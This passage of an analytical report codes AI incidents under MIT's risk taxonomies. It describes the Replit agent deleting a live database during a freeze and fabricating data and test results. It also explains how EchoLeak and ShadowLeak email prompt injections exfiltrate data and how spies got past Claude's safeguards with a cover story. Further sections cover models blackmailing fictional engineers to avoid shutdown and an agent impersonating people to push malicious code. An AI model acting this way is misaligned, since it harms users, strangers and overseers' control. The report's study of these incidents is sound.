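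Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Masad's reply confirms the deletion and the backups, the facts that matter most for classifying the incident. The agent's explanation of its own behaviour is much weaker evidence. It said it "panicked", as a person might write in an apology, but a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason matches the process that led to the action.

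The order of events is also uncertain. SFist presents the invented data as part of a cover-up, while the AI Incident Database's summary of *Incident 1152* mentions fake data and fabricated test results but doesn't specify whether they came before or after the deletion. If the agent invented the data earlier, it can't have done so to hide the deletion.

### Entity, intent and timing

The AI Incident Database publishes a coding of the event in MIT's taxonomies, marked "Machine-Classified": AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment, and 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness. The Incident Tracker's codes aren't an independent check, because they come from the same language-model tool, which the AI Incident Database describes as processing its full set of reports. The coding argued below is this report's own. It has the same four codes, but the entity and the subdomain could reasonably have been coded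 differently.

Timing is the easiest axis. It concerns the deployment of the AI system, and Replit's agent was already available to end users, so the incident counts as Post-deployment even though Lemkin's application was unfinished.

The entity code depends on who or what a source presents as the main cause. The press reports present the agent, which ran the commands though no one had asked it to, so the code is AI. A coder who had only Masad's reply could reasonably choose Human. If the company can prevent such deletions by separating two databases, its earlier decision to leave them connected was also a cause, and Slattery and colleagues count design choices and improper use among human causes. Other is also defensible under its newer wording, because the loss required both an agent that ran the commands and people who had given it access.

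The repository classifies intent as Unintentional if the loss was an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Lemkin's goal was a working application, and nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing any task that required destroying the data. The definition concerns the outcome, so an unexpected loss counts as Unintentional even if the agent issued the commands deliberately.

The invented data is harder to classify by intent. Fabricated test results could be an expected outcome for an agent whose goal is to make its work look finished, which would make them Intentional. A single intent code for the whole incident has to be based on either the deletion or the fabrication, and the deletion did more of the harm.

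### Trust, control and false statements

One alternative a coder should consider before choosing 7.3 is subdomain 5.1, Overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people who trust or depend on an AI system beyond its abilities. Slattery and colleagues describe people letting a system advise, decide or act in risky situations it is poorly equipped for, as when someone in a mental health crisis asks a chatbot for therapy and gets destructive advice. People may also credit a fluent system with human qualities and then follow its suggestions too readily or disclose personal information, which manipulators can exploit. Over time, users may withdraw from other people or lose the ability to make independent decisions.

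Only misplaced trust in a risky situation resembles Lemkin's case. He let an agent work where it could reach live data, apparently with little protection beyond his instructions, and for a while he believed its output about rollback. A coder who stressed these choices would pick Human and Unintentional, the usual pair in 5.1. But Lemkin didn't trust the agent blindly, since he ordered it to stop making changes and to show him its proposals first. Users can reasonably expect a commercial product to follow such an order. On X he asked how anyone could use the tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

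Code 5.1 is a serious runner-up because, as an experienced engineer might point out, nobody should rely on a chat instruction to protect live data. But using 5.1 as the only code would put the fault mainly on the user and make better user warnings the obvious remedy, and those warnings would not have changed the agent's access to the database.

Subdomain 5.2 (Loss of human agency and autonomy) also seems at first to fit, because Lemkin had kept the decision about changes for himself and the agent made that decision without him.

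Slattery and colleagues describe slower and larger harms under subdomain 5.2. People may think less critically once AI systems do their analytical and creative work. They may lose their sense of free will if they rely on AI for choices ranging from meals to careers. Organisations may hand over control to save money or keep up with competitors, until many people lose their jobs or feel helpless. One deletion that the owner could reverse is a poor match for this subdomain. It would fit a company that had let agents run its databases for years and no longer employed anyone who could run them.

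The agent's claim about rollback fits 3.1 False or misleading information well. It gave Lemkin a false belief and delayed his recovery. Slattery and colleagues list outdated knowledge as a common source of such errors and material harm as one of their results. Masad's statement that the agent lacked the right documentation supports this classification.

The invented users and test results fit 3.1 less well, because that subdomain covers only inadvertent falsehoods. Its longer description doesn't cover a system that misleads people when no human wants it to. If the agent invented the data to conceal a failure, 7.1 or 7.2 would be closer, since both definitions mention deception. None of these falsehoods is known to have caused the deletion, so 3.1 is a second code at best. Readers who see only the single published code will not learn that the agent misreported anything.

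Subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, is defined broadly enough to cover any system that acts against its users' goals. This agent did so, but almost any harmful error would also qualify. The subdomain's name is narrower because it implies that the system has a goal of its own. A deliberate cover-up would be the best evidence of such a goal, but the public record doesn't establish one. Language models often invent data and misstate facts about software without any sign of having their own goal, and the agent acknowledged the unauthorised commands once Lemkin asked. This report therefore does not classify the deletion under 7.1, though internal logs could change that.

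### Four situations in one subdomain

That leaves 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness, which covers four situations: a missing skill, unfamiliar conditions, disturbed inputs and design oversights. Slattery and colleagues illustrate a missing skill with a healthcare system that schedules treatment efficiently but can't take justice between patients into account. Unfamiliar conditions can cause a system to fail even at a skill it has, if it learned the skill in a way that doesn't work outside the training examples.

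The Replit deletion could fall under any of these. The model may have lacked the skill to keep following a prohibition through a long session. It may have learned to follow instructions mainly on tasks where success meant changing something, so that an order to change nothing was unfamiliar. A disturbed input, in this case a query that unexpectedly returned no rows, might have prompted the commands. These three explanations are guesses about the model's internals. The design oversight is much better established. The commands took effect on the live database, so no safeguard in the software enforced the freeze.

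Because 7.3 includes both the model's errors and the designers' oversights, agent errors with different causes and remedies receive the same code. The table shows four faults, any of which could leave a database empty. The assignments are this report's own.

| Fault | Situation in 7.3 | Main remedy | Part in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction, for example by taking "the test data" to mean the live data | Missing skill | A better model, or a step in which the user confirms the agent's plan | No clear sign of it |
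| The agent acts against an instruction that was clear | Missing skill or unfamiliar conditions | A lock outside the model that blocks changes during a freeze | Reported by Lemkin |
| The agent has access it does not need | Design oversight | Separate databases and narrower permissions | Confirmed in substance by Masad's reply |
| No backup exists | Design oversight | Automatic copies and practice in restoring them | Absent: a backup existed, though the agent's messages denied that recovery was possible |

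The missing backup is the most doubtful entry. Backups are part of ordinary computer administration, and lacking one does not cause an agent to delete data. But if a company sells an agent that can change databases, a way to undo those changes is a technical safeguard against unintended consequences, and Slattery and colleagues mention the lack of such safeguards. A coder could place the resulting loss in 7.3 with only a slightly loose reading of the text.

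The code "lack of capability" gives little indication of how to fix the problem. Masad announced separate databases to limit what the agent could reach, a planning mode to make a freeze enforceable, and a documentation search that might prevent false statements about rollback. None of these was a more capable model. An engineer who saw only that phrase would probably start with the model, and might leave the live database exposed to the next one.

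A second deletion in the same month had a different cause. The AI Incident Database links the Replit case to Incident 1178, in which Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through a computer's command line, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. Vanlightly recounts that the user, Anurag Gupta, was only trying out the tool. This report codes the case as AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment and 7.3, the same as the Replit case. But the Gemini failure calls for an agent that checks the result of each step before taking the next, while the Replit failure calls for a lock that enforces the freeze. A researcher who filters for these four codes to study whether agents respect prohibitions would get both incidents and couldn't use the codes to tell them apart.

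The Causal Taxonomy can separate some of these faults. A coder who blamed excessive permissions or a missing backup on the designers could choose Human and Unintentional. The misread and the ignored instruction would stay under AI and Unintentional. This helps only if coders read more than the headline, because headline writers tend to blame the agent for such events. Two of the five reports that the AI Incident Database collected on the Replit case have "goes rogue" in the title. Even if coders always chose the right entity, each group would still contain two different faults.

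### The case for keeping 7.3 broad

The breadth of subdomain 7.3 is at least partly defensible. The subdomain covers unreliable systems, and an agent that deletes a database during a freeze is unreliable. Splitting it into four subdomains, one for each kind of malfunction, would also make little sense in a classification of the literature, because many frameworks mention failure or unreliability without describing the mechanism. Whoever classified them would have to guess, which would break the rule of following the literal wording.

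Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomies may give up some accuracy for clarity, simplicity and exhaustiveness, and that specific purposes such as technical risk evaluation will require adapting them. They also note that the database does not distinguish an instrumental risk, such as a poorly trained system, from the harm it leads to. They add that addressing many risks presented as being about AI requires people to change how they design, develop, govern or use it. Subdomain 7.3 was therefore not meant to identify which part Replit should fix.

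When classifying incidents, a correct broad code may also be better than a narrow one based on a guess, because news reports rarely include the logs that would show whether an agent misread an instruction or disregarded it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* calls this kind of uncertainty unavoidable.

A competing classification of the same event lends this some support. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that automatically collects and labels news about AI incidents. The machine-generated text of its entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse". It also lists two types of harm that the MIT subdomain code leaves out, economic or property damage and damage to reputation. But it doesn't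 identify who misused the agent or how, and it reports permanent data loss, which conflicts with the rollback that Vanlightly describes. The extra detail therefore includes at least one probable error that code 7.3 avoids.

The defence is convincing for the database of risks but weaker for the Incident Tracker, whose users want to learn from what went wrong. Some important distinctions don't require access to the model's internals. The user or the company can report whether an agent could change live data and whether the owner could restore it, and in the Replit case both facts became public within days. The subdomain code omits these facts as well as the guesses about the model.

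The loss of detail also makes trends harder to interpret. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that subdomain 7.3's share of incidents fell. Besides growth in other kinds of incident, the fall could reflect better models, tighter limits on what agents can access, or more users who had backups and never reported their losses. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its live database would need to know which of these happened.

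## Attackers who work through agents

The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database was unintended, but a person can also use an agent to do damage deliberately, and that person need not be the agent's rightful user. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could take over Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside a company's mail and files, by sending a single email. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a group of spies had used its coding agent to break into other organisations' computers. This report places the two cases in different subdomains but gives them the same causal codes, because in both a human causes the harm intentionally after deployment. The codes don't record whose agent was used or how much of the work it did.

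### EchoLeak: a hijacked assistant

Copilot drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions using a company's own records. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. When an employee asks a question, the system searches the mail and files the employee can read and adds relevant passages to the text the language model uses to write its answer. That text can include both a confidential plan and an email from a stranger, and the model cannot reliably tell which passages are instructions and which are only information.

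In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a way to exploit this weakness, and in June it published the flaw as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. Later, when the employee asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions, and produces an answer that sends confidential data to a server the attacker controls. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and nothing in the answer points to the email.

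The attack got past Microsoft's filter against planted instructions and its safeguards against data leaking through Copilot's answers. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

EchoLeak is a proven weakness with no known victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" from an AI system in commercial use, but their timeline lists only Aim's demonstration and no actual theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it more cautiously as a controlled research chain. The demonstration is still useful to a coder because it shows what each party would have to do. The codings below treat the attack as Aim showed it could happen.

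Even specialists disagreed about how serious EchoLeak was. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. They disagreed even though both said an attacker could reach the flaw over a network without any privileges or any action by the user, and both used a scale with much more detailed rules than the repository's.

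One could also object that Copilot was barely an agent here. It searched, selected and wrote over several steps without further direction, but it couldn't send an email on its own, and the data left through other software that displayed its answer. This objection mostly doesn't apply to ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration involving ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The agent was connected to a user's Gmail account, and hidden instructions in an email made it look for sensitive information in the inbox and send it to the attacker's website. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. The agent ran on the provider's servers, so the victim's computers might hold no trace of the transfer.

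### GTG-1002: an agent under the attackers' direction

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that the company first noticed as suspicious activity in mid-September. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and added ways to flag similar attacks.

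The attackers first got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Companies do pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weak points, so the same commands can be legal or criminal depending on whether the owner agreed. An agent that receives only the commands and a cover story has little to check the story against.

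Anthropic estimated that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the company said the attackers used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyber attacks themselves". This goes beyond the cyberattacks in Weidinger's taxonomy, where a model helps write code and a person carries out the attack.

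The table lists the parties to each case. For EchoLeak, the attacker is the one in the researchers' scenario.

| Party | EchoLeak | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with no access to Copilot, who sends the email in order to obtain confidential data | The group, which set the task and lied about its purpose in order to spy |
| Agent | Copilot, which retrieves the data and follows the planted instructions; no sign of a goal of its own | Claude Code, which carried out most of the operation under a false description of it; no sign of a goal of its own |
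| User | An employee who asks an ordinary question and wants a useful answer | The attackers themselves |
| Developer | Microsoft, which wanted a useful and secure product and whose safeguards failed | Anthropic, which prohibited such use and whose safeguards failed at first |
| Victim | The employee's organisation, which wants its data kept private | About 30 organisations, some of which the attackers entered |

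The two columns differ most in the row for the user. The user in EchoLeak is on the victim's side and does nothing wrong, while the user in the espionage campaign is the attacker. The Causal Taxonomy does not record this difference because it covers who caused the harm but not whom the agent was supposed to serve.

### How much the agent did

If the figure of 80 to 90% measured human labour saved, people would have done only 10 to 20% of the work, and a team of the same size could run five to ten times as many operations in the same hours. Attackers could then go after organisations they currently ignore for lack of staff.

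But the figure could also measure the agent's share of the steps, which can differ widely from its share of the decisions. Suppose an agent issues 900 of the 1,000 commands in an operation, or 90%, and people issue the other 100. If those 100 commands include choosing the targets and deciding which data to take, people still made the decisions that turned a series of technical steps into espionage. An agent that works quickly and issues many small commands will raise its share of the steps without changing its share of the decisions.

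Few outsiders can check the figure, since it comes from Anthropic's own investigation. The law firm and The Hacker News repeat the company's account without independently confirming it. Anthropic may gain from a story about how capable its models are, but it gains nothing from the news that its product broke into other people's computers. The estimate is probably good enough to support the claim that Claude did a large part of the hands-on work, but it is not precise enough to compare this campaign with another one.

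### One answer on the entity axis

This report codes the espionage as Human, Intentional and Post-deployment. The cause is human because Slattery and colleagues include improper use in that category. The intrusions were intentional because the group wanted to enter those organisations, which made them an expected outcome of its goal. The timing is post-deployment because Claude Code was already available to customers.

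The human code has the advantage of not depending on this uncertain percentage. People started the campaign and wanted the result, whether Claude did 90% of the work or 40%. The code is therefore right for anyone concerned with guilt, because spies shouldn't be able to shift the blame to their software by automating more of the job.

Yet the same code applies to a hacker who asks a chatbot to explain an error message and does everything else by hand. A researcher who filters the repository's categories for intentional human cyberattacks would get both that hacker and GTG-1002. To find out whether agents are taking over the work of hacking, the researcher would have to read each case, because the entity code doesn't show how much of the work the human did.

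EchoLeak is harder to code. This report again codes the entity as Human and the intent as Intentional, because the attacker writes the instructions, wants the data and could not get it without the email. A coder could instead choose AI because Copilot selected the confidential material and put it into the answer. Choosing Other is also reasonable, since the leak needed both the attacker's email and Copilot's response to it.

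Each choice leaves out something important. AI leaves out the attacker. Other covers both parties, but it is also the code for a case whose cause is unknown. Human leaves out how the attacker got the data. He had no account at the company and no way to question Copilot, so he could obtain data only through the employee's access, which Copilot used while following his instructions.

If an attacker sends the same email to a trainee and to the finance director, the flaw and the codes are the same, but one copy might expose a few training documents and the other the company's accounts. The harm depends on what the recipient is allowed to read. Aim calls this kind of failure an "LLM scope violation". Security engineers have long called the general pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program uses authority it legitimately holds on behalf of someone who doesn't hold it.

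Adding a level for two causes to the axis would not distinguish EchoLeak from the espionage campaign. The first draft of the Causal Taxonomy had such a level, called "Both", for risks that came partly from the AI system and partly from outside it. Its example was an AI that people program to seek independence and that then begins to improve itself. EchoLeak and the espionage campaign would both have fitted this level, since each involved an attacker and an agent. But "Both" would not have recorded that the agent worked against its user in EchoLeak and for its user in the espionage campaign.

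EchoLeak's timing can also be classified in two ways. The attack happens while companies are using Copilot, which makes it Post-deployment. However, Slattery and colleagues give vulnerabilities caused by coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, and the weakness existed before anyone sent the email. Someone who treats the flaw as the risk could therefore choose Pre-deployment. This report classifies the attack, and so chooses Post-deployment, because the flaw leaks no data unless someone exploits it.

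### Security, privacy or robustness

Three subdomains compete for EchoLeak: 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks, 2.1 Compromise of privacy, and 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness.

Slattery and colleagues describe four kinds of security problem under 2.2. Weaknesses can come from the tools used to build a system, such as code generators and machine-learning frameworks. They can also come from external tools connected to a finished system, which may be unreliable or controlled by an attacker. Physical equipment and networks can have weaknesses too, including the graphics processors used to train a model. An attacker can also manipulate the AI system directly, by interfering with what it learns and how it reads its inputs, or by giving it instructions that lead to unsafe output.

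EchoLeak fits the last kind best. The preprint's example of an attack by instruction is jailbreaking, where someone words a request so that a model produces what its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreaker usually types the request directly, whereas the attacker in EchoLeak sends instructions by email and never types anything into Copilot. The description doesn't mention this indirect route, but it doesn't exclude it either. Copilot's connection to the mailbox also resembles the second kind, since it lets outsiders place text in front of the model.

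Subdomain 2.1 covers sensitive information that people or corporations haven't agreed to share, such as medical records or a company's confidential files. The accidental causes include models that memorise personal data during training and later reproduce it, and models that infer private traits from a user's past conversations. Slattery and colleagues also mention Samsung employees who disclosed confidential company information while using ChatGPT for coding help. The deliberate causes include systems designed to get users to reveal private information, attacks that reveal whose records a developer used for training, and prompts written to extract sensitive data from a model.

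EchoLeak's result clearly belongs here, but its mechanism fits less well, because most of these examples involve data that a model has absorbed in training or learned from its users. Copilot looked up the data when the employee asked a question and didn't need to have memorised it, so removing personal information from the training text, a natural remedy for memorisation, would not have prevented the leak.

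This report classifies the case under 2.2, mainly because the definition of 2.2 covers both the exploitable weakness and the resulting "data and privacy breaches." The definition of 2.1 covers the breach but doesn't require an attack. A coder who can't decide could assign domain 2, Privacy and security, without a subdomain, as the team did with some records. That would reflect the doubt, but an engineer looking for attacks on AI systems would have to search all of domain 2 to find the case.

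The choice also depends on what an investigator knows. Suppose a company finds its files on the internet and establishes that they passed through Copilot, but never discovers the email. It would report that its assistant leaked confidential data. A coder who followed that report would choose AI, Unintentional and 2.1, the usual combination in that subdomain, so the record would not look odd. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were both hard for a victim to notice, so some real hijackings could enter an incident database as ordinary leaks.

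The attack could be classified under subdomain 7.3, whose description includes adversarial inputs, because Copilot failed on one. Reddy and Gujral explain that language models treat everything in their prompt as a possible instruction, and that nobody can check free-form language as strictly as a form with fixed fields. This is a limitation of the model, and a model that reliably distinguished what its user wanted from other people's text would have resisted the attack.

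The recommended fixes weaken the case for 7.3 because nearly all of them change the system around the model. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal documents, giving the assistant no more access than it needs, checking where each passage came from, and filtering inputs and outputs. Microsoft reportedly added options that keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts, though its answers may then miss something useful. A coder who chose 7.3 would point readers towards a better model, but the practical advice is to assume that the model can be fooled and to limit the damage.

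A security classification that allows several categories per attack describes this case more fully. Reddy and Gujral compare each step of the attack with a list of the ten main risks to language-model applications, published by OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. They classify the planted instructions as prompt injection, the retrieval of the email as excessive agency, the data leak as insecure output handling and disclosure of sensitive information, and the lack of a warning to the user as overreliance. The attack involves at least five of the ten categories, and an engineer can see which safeguard failed at which step. Doing the same for the repository's 1,725 risks would take far more work, and most of its source documents don't describe an attack in enough detail.

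### Where the taxonomy works

The espionage campaign is much easier to classify. Subdomain 4.2 (Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm) covers large-scale damage from hacking or weapons, as well as the use of AI to gain an advantage over political or strategic rivals, which includes state-sponsored espionage against companies and government agencies. Slattery and colleagues expect AI to make cyberattacks more frequent, severe and precise, to make malware cheaper, and to let people with little technical experience produce it. They also describe systems that search automatically for weaknesses in widely used software and coordinate several lines of attack at once, which is close to what Anthropic reported.

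The rest of 4.2 concerns weapons. The preprint mentions help with designing biological weapons, a drug company that used generative AI to design 40,000 chemical nerve agents in under six hours, and AI in drones, combat aircraft and nuclear arsenals. These are very different from a spy campaign that steals documents, but the subdomain combines them. Someone who studies cyberattacks would have to separate them from bioweapons by hand, because, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, their categories don't record the threat vector, such as biological or cyber.

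The short definition is also slightly narrower than the subdomain's name. It mentions developing cyber weapons, for instance by writing malware, but not using an agent to carry out an intrusion, so a coder who reads it literally might hesitate to classify an intrusion here. The longer description removes the problem, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website describes the domain as intentional misuse of AI by bad actors for purposes that include cyberattacks.

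Claude's skill at breaking into computers is one of the dangerous capabilities listed in subdomain 7.2, but according to the preprint, domain 4 covers the result when people direct such capabilities. In the preprint, those people include both criminals and "legitimate" actors such as state intelligence agencies, so a coder doesn't need to decide which description fits GTG-1002. Subdomain 7.2 was split off to cover the capability itself and remains useful for that.

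Subdomain 2.2 is a stronger candidate, because the attackers had to manipulate Claude with a false story before they could use it, which made the AI system a target as well as a tool. It would be the right code for a report that dealt only with how the group got past Anthropic's safeguards. Subdomain 4.2 fits the campaign as a whole better, because the harm fell on the organisations that the group broke into. Anthropic's response also fits 4.2, since the company banned the attackers' accounts and set up detection for others who try the same thing.

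This report therefore codes GTG-1002 under subdomain 4.2, with more confidence than any earlier case. The case involves a human attacker, as is typical of that subdomain, and readers looking for agents that attack computers on someone's orders will find it where they expect to.

### The precedent of autonomous weapons

The campaign can still be called human-caused even though a machine did most of it. Slattery and colleagues faced the same difficulty with lethal autonomous weapons, which they placed in 4.2 as mostly a matter of "purposeful decisions made by humans controlling the weapons". A commander who releases such a weapon knows that it will hit something and wants it to, even if he doesn't know which vehicle it will hit.

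The same reasoning applies readily to GTG-1002. The group chose to spy, even though it may not have known which command Claude would run next. If human misuse can include the use of a weapon that picks its own target, it can also include the use of an agent that picks its own route into a network.

The precedent is limited because, according to the preprint, such weapons can also fail and cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose Claude had mistyped an address during the campaign and shut down the computers of a hospital that the spies had no interest in. This report would code the espionage as Human, Intentional and 4.2, but the hospital's loss as AI, Unintentional and 7.3. A single code for the whole operation would leave out one of these harms. The precedent also does not cover intrusions that no person ordered.

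EchoLeak is hard to fit to the precedent for a different reason. The passage assumes that the people who control a weapon are the ones with the harmful purpose. In EchoLeak, the attacker takes control of a Copilot that the employee is entitled to control, for as long as it takes to answer one question. The nearest military case, which the preprint doesn't discuss, would be a drone that the enemy takes over in flight. The enemy would be to blame for whatever the drone then hit, but the army that owned it would also want to know how the enemy had been able to send it orders. Code 2.2 is more useful for that question.

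## An agent that blackmails or pressures a person

The spies who used Claude Code wanted to break into other people's computers, so someone coding that case could trace the harm to a human purpose. But an agent can also threaten or deceive someone when nobody has told it to. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment called Agentic Misalignment, in which language models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used invented identities to pressure a real programmer to accept malicious code. The repository describes blackmail and manipulation as things that people do with AI, which fits neither case. The intent code for both depends on whether an AI system can intend anything.

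### The blackmail experiment

The experiment placed models from across the industry in fictional situations where they could act through tools. Instructions gave each model a strong goal, and a threatened shutdown would keep the model from reaching it. The model could avoid the shutdown by doing something unethical, such as blackmail. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because it gives a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave without real consequences.

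*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits the experiment to find out why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had blackmailed people. Averaged over three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for crimes), Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. In one of the paper's training experiments, the blackmail rate was 65% before the new training. These percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone, because the researchers built each scene around the harmful option.

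The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might not have covered situations of this kind. They now favour the third explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so it gave the model little guidance on how to behave as an agent. They think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go.

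In one test, researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although the rate was still high for Claude. The safety training therefore seems to have been partly tied to a character, so it had less effect when the model played a different one. In another test, the researchers trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. The model then misbehaved less in scenarios designed to tempt it, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

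If this explanation is right, it supports the complaint that the setting was artificial, because the model may have been writing fiction. It is not very reassuring, though, because a model that mistakes a real inbox for fiction can still send someone a threat.

Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets full marks on the test and never blackmails, according to *Anthropic finds answer*, a 2026 report by the German technology site heise. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence for a general improvement because they are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios built like the test. Anthropic also withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, according to company documentation quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic's *teaching claude why*, which covers the same research,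 adds that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed but still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

The way the training worked is a better reason for optimism. About 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing the temptation lowered Sonnet 4's average only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma but never has to act itself, did at least as well. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons generalises better than training the behaviour alone. The experiments used models whose initial training came before the blackmail test was published. Newer models' training data may include descriptions of the test, which makes their perfect scores harder to interpret.

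### What the agents did in the British test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests advanced models, in part to find out whether attackers could misuse them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks for hacking exercises, in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

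In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates aren't good estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

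That agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code. According to AISI's technical report, excerpted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent then wrote under invented names to both of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It also hid instructions in a bug report, intending another AI coding tool to carry them out. A suspicious user ran the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

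When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to post a supposedly separate review saying the code was safe, and thanked that account for its help. SC Media, a security news outlet, identifies the project as myNetwork and the person who gave the warning as 24-year-old Sinan Can Demir, whom the agent tried to discredit. A maintainer rejected the change. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases because the agents were stopped by people's vigilance and no technical barrier would have stopped them.

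AISI detected the activity through its monitoring only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent used an internet connection that AISI had given it, so it had not broken out of its test environment.

Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given the open connection and the missing filters. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled them. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. The test conditions explain how the agent could reach the maintainers, but don't fully explain why it lied to them without being asked to.

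### Manipulation as a crime or as a malfunction

Subdomain 4.3, Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation, seems to fit both cases because its short definition mentions blackmail and the targeted manipulation of beliefs or behaviour. But the longer description by Slattery and colleagues gives examples of people using AI. Students and researchers submit generated essays and papers, and fraudsters quickly build convincing websites. Fake social media accounts use generated faces to look trustworthy. People can also train a model on someone's voice or writing and then ask that person's friends for money or secrets. Others make deepfakes, including sexual images, to humiliate or extort their victims, who may lose jobs or face harassment even after the fake has been exposed.

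The British case closely resembles parts of this list, since a false account vouched for the code and the emails carried false names. The culprit doesn't fit, though, because a person uses AI to get something in each of the examples, and the definition of 4.3 also requires a personal advantage. Staying switched on is arguably an advantage for the model that blackmails an engineer, but it is harder to see what personal advantage an agent gets from solving a practice exercise. AISI did want the exercise solved, but it gained nothing from deceiving a maintainer.

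Subdomain 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, doesn't require a human culprit. Slattery and colleagues first describe very capable systems that escape control and whose objectives differ from people's. They say this can result from reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, or from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal in training that makes it behave in unintended ways in new situations. A system's goals can also drift over time.

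According to the description, a misaligned system may resist being shut down, since it can't achieve anything once switched off. It may seek money, energy or other resources because these are useful for almost any goal. It may behave well while it believes people are watching and hide what it plans to do later. It may also manipulate or coerce people into harmful acts they would otherwise refuse, such as giving it access to weapons. Slattery and colleagues warn especially about systems that combine several abilities. A system that knows when it is unobserved, can mislead its users and can pressure them into supplying resources could use those resources to copy itself and avoid a shutdown.

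Blackmail to prevent a shutdown fits this description very well because it combines resistance to control with coercion, so this report codes the blackmail scenario under 7.1. The case for 7.1 is less clear in the British test, where the agent was pursuing a goal that AISI had set and only its methods conflicted with what people wanted. But the subdomain's definition is broader than its name, and deceiving a stranger breaks ethical standards even when the goal isn't the agent's own.

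The boundary between 7.1 and domain 4 depends on who directs the agent. In their description of 7.2, Slattery and colleagues contrast a system that uses dangerous capabilities at a human's direction with one that uses them to pursue its own goals, and they place the second kind in 7.1. AISI directed the agent to solve an exercise and did not direct it to attack outsiders, so this report prefers 7.1 here too.

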